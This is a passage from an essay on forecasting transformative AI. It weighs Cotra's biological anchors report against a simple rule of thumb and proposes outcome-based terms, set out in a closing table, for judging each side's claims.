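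It isn't clear that the report was the best forecast. The rule that something has an even chance of lasting twice as long as it already has gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, slightly more than Cotra's model did, and anyone can apply it in a minute. If TAI arrives by then, the rule will have done at least as well on that question as the 169-page report. The report's advantage is that people could dispute its parts. Hobbhahn and Kokotajlo could replace one number and see how the date changed, which isn't possible with a rule of thumb.

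### What would have counted as losing

All five arguments are easier to judge if the person making them has to say what they would have said after the opposite result. The martingale rule applies to trust in a method as well as to forecasts of an event. Suppose someone gives Cotra's method a 50% chance of being sound and TAI a 40% chance of arriving before 2040. If an arrival before 2040 would lower their trust in the method to 30%, no arrival by then has to raise it to about 63%, because 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 63 is about 50. An early arrival can't lower their trust unless the opposite result would have raised it.

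Yudkowsky's remark about coincidence suggests that he would have given the report no credit if TAI had arrived in 2050. That view is consistent with his argument against the method, which doesn't depend on the outcome. But it means that he and his supporters shouldn't present an early arrival as proof that the method was bad. The LessWrong reply argues that a forecast is proved by whether it was correct. By that standard, Cotra would be the winner if TAI came in 2050, whatever the flaws in her method.

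Defenders of the report face the same test. Someone who believes the model is sound once algorithmic progress is corrected has in effect made a new, much bolder forecast. Suppose the corrected model gives TAI an 80% chance by the end of 2040, where the original gave about 26%. If 2040 passes without TAI, the original will have given that outcome about 74% and the corrected model 20%, a likelihood ratio of about 3.7 to 1 in favor of the original.

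It is too late to make anyone commit to terms in 2020, but most of the outcomes are still open. These are terms that I think each side could reasonably accept now:

| Claim | Result that should count against it |
|---|---|
| The early date was inside the distribution | None, so it earns only the score for the stated probability |
| One wrong number spoiled a sound model | No TAI by the end of 2040 |
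| The errors in the anchors cancelled | The first transformative model needs less than 10^31 or more than 10^38 FLOP in 2020 terms |
| Yudkowsky was right about the date | TAI arrives after 2050 |
| Yudkowsky was right about the reason | TAI arrives through larger versions of today's models, with no drastic change in method |
| Nobody had a better method | A simple rule published by 2020 gets a better score on the same dates |

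Someone would still have to decide what counts as a drastic change in method, ideally before TAI arrives, while nobody knows which answer would help their side.
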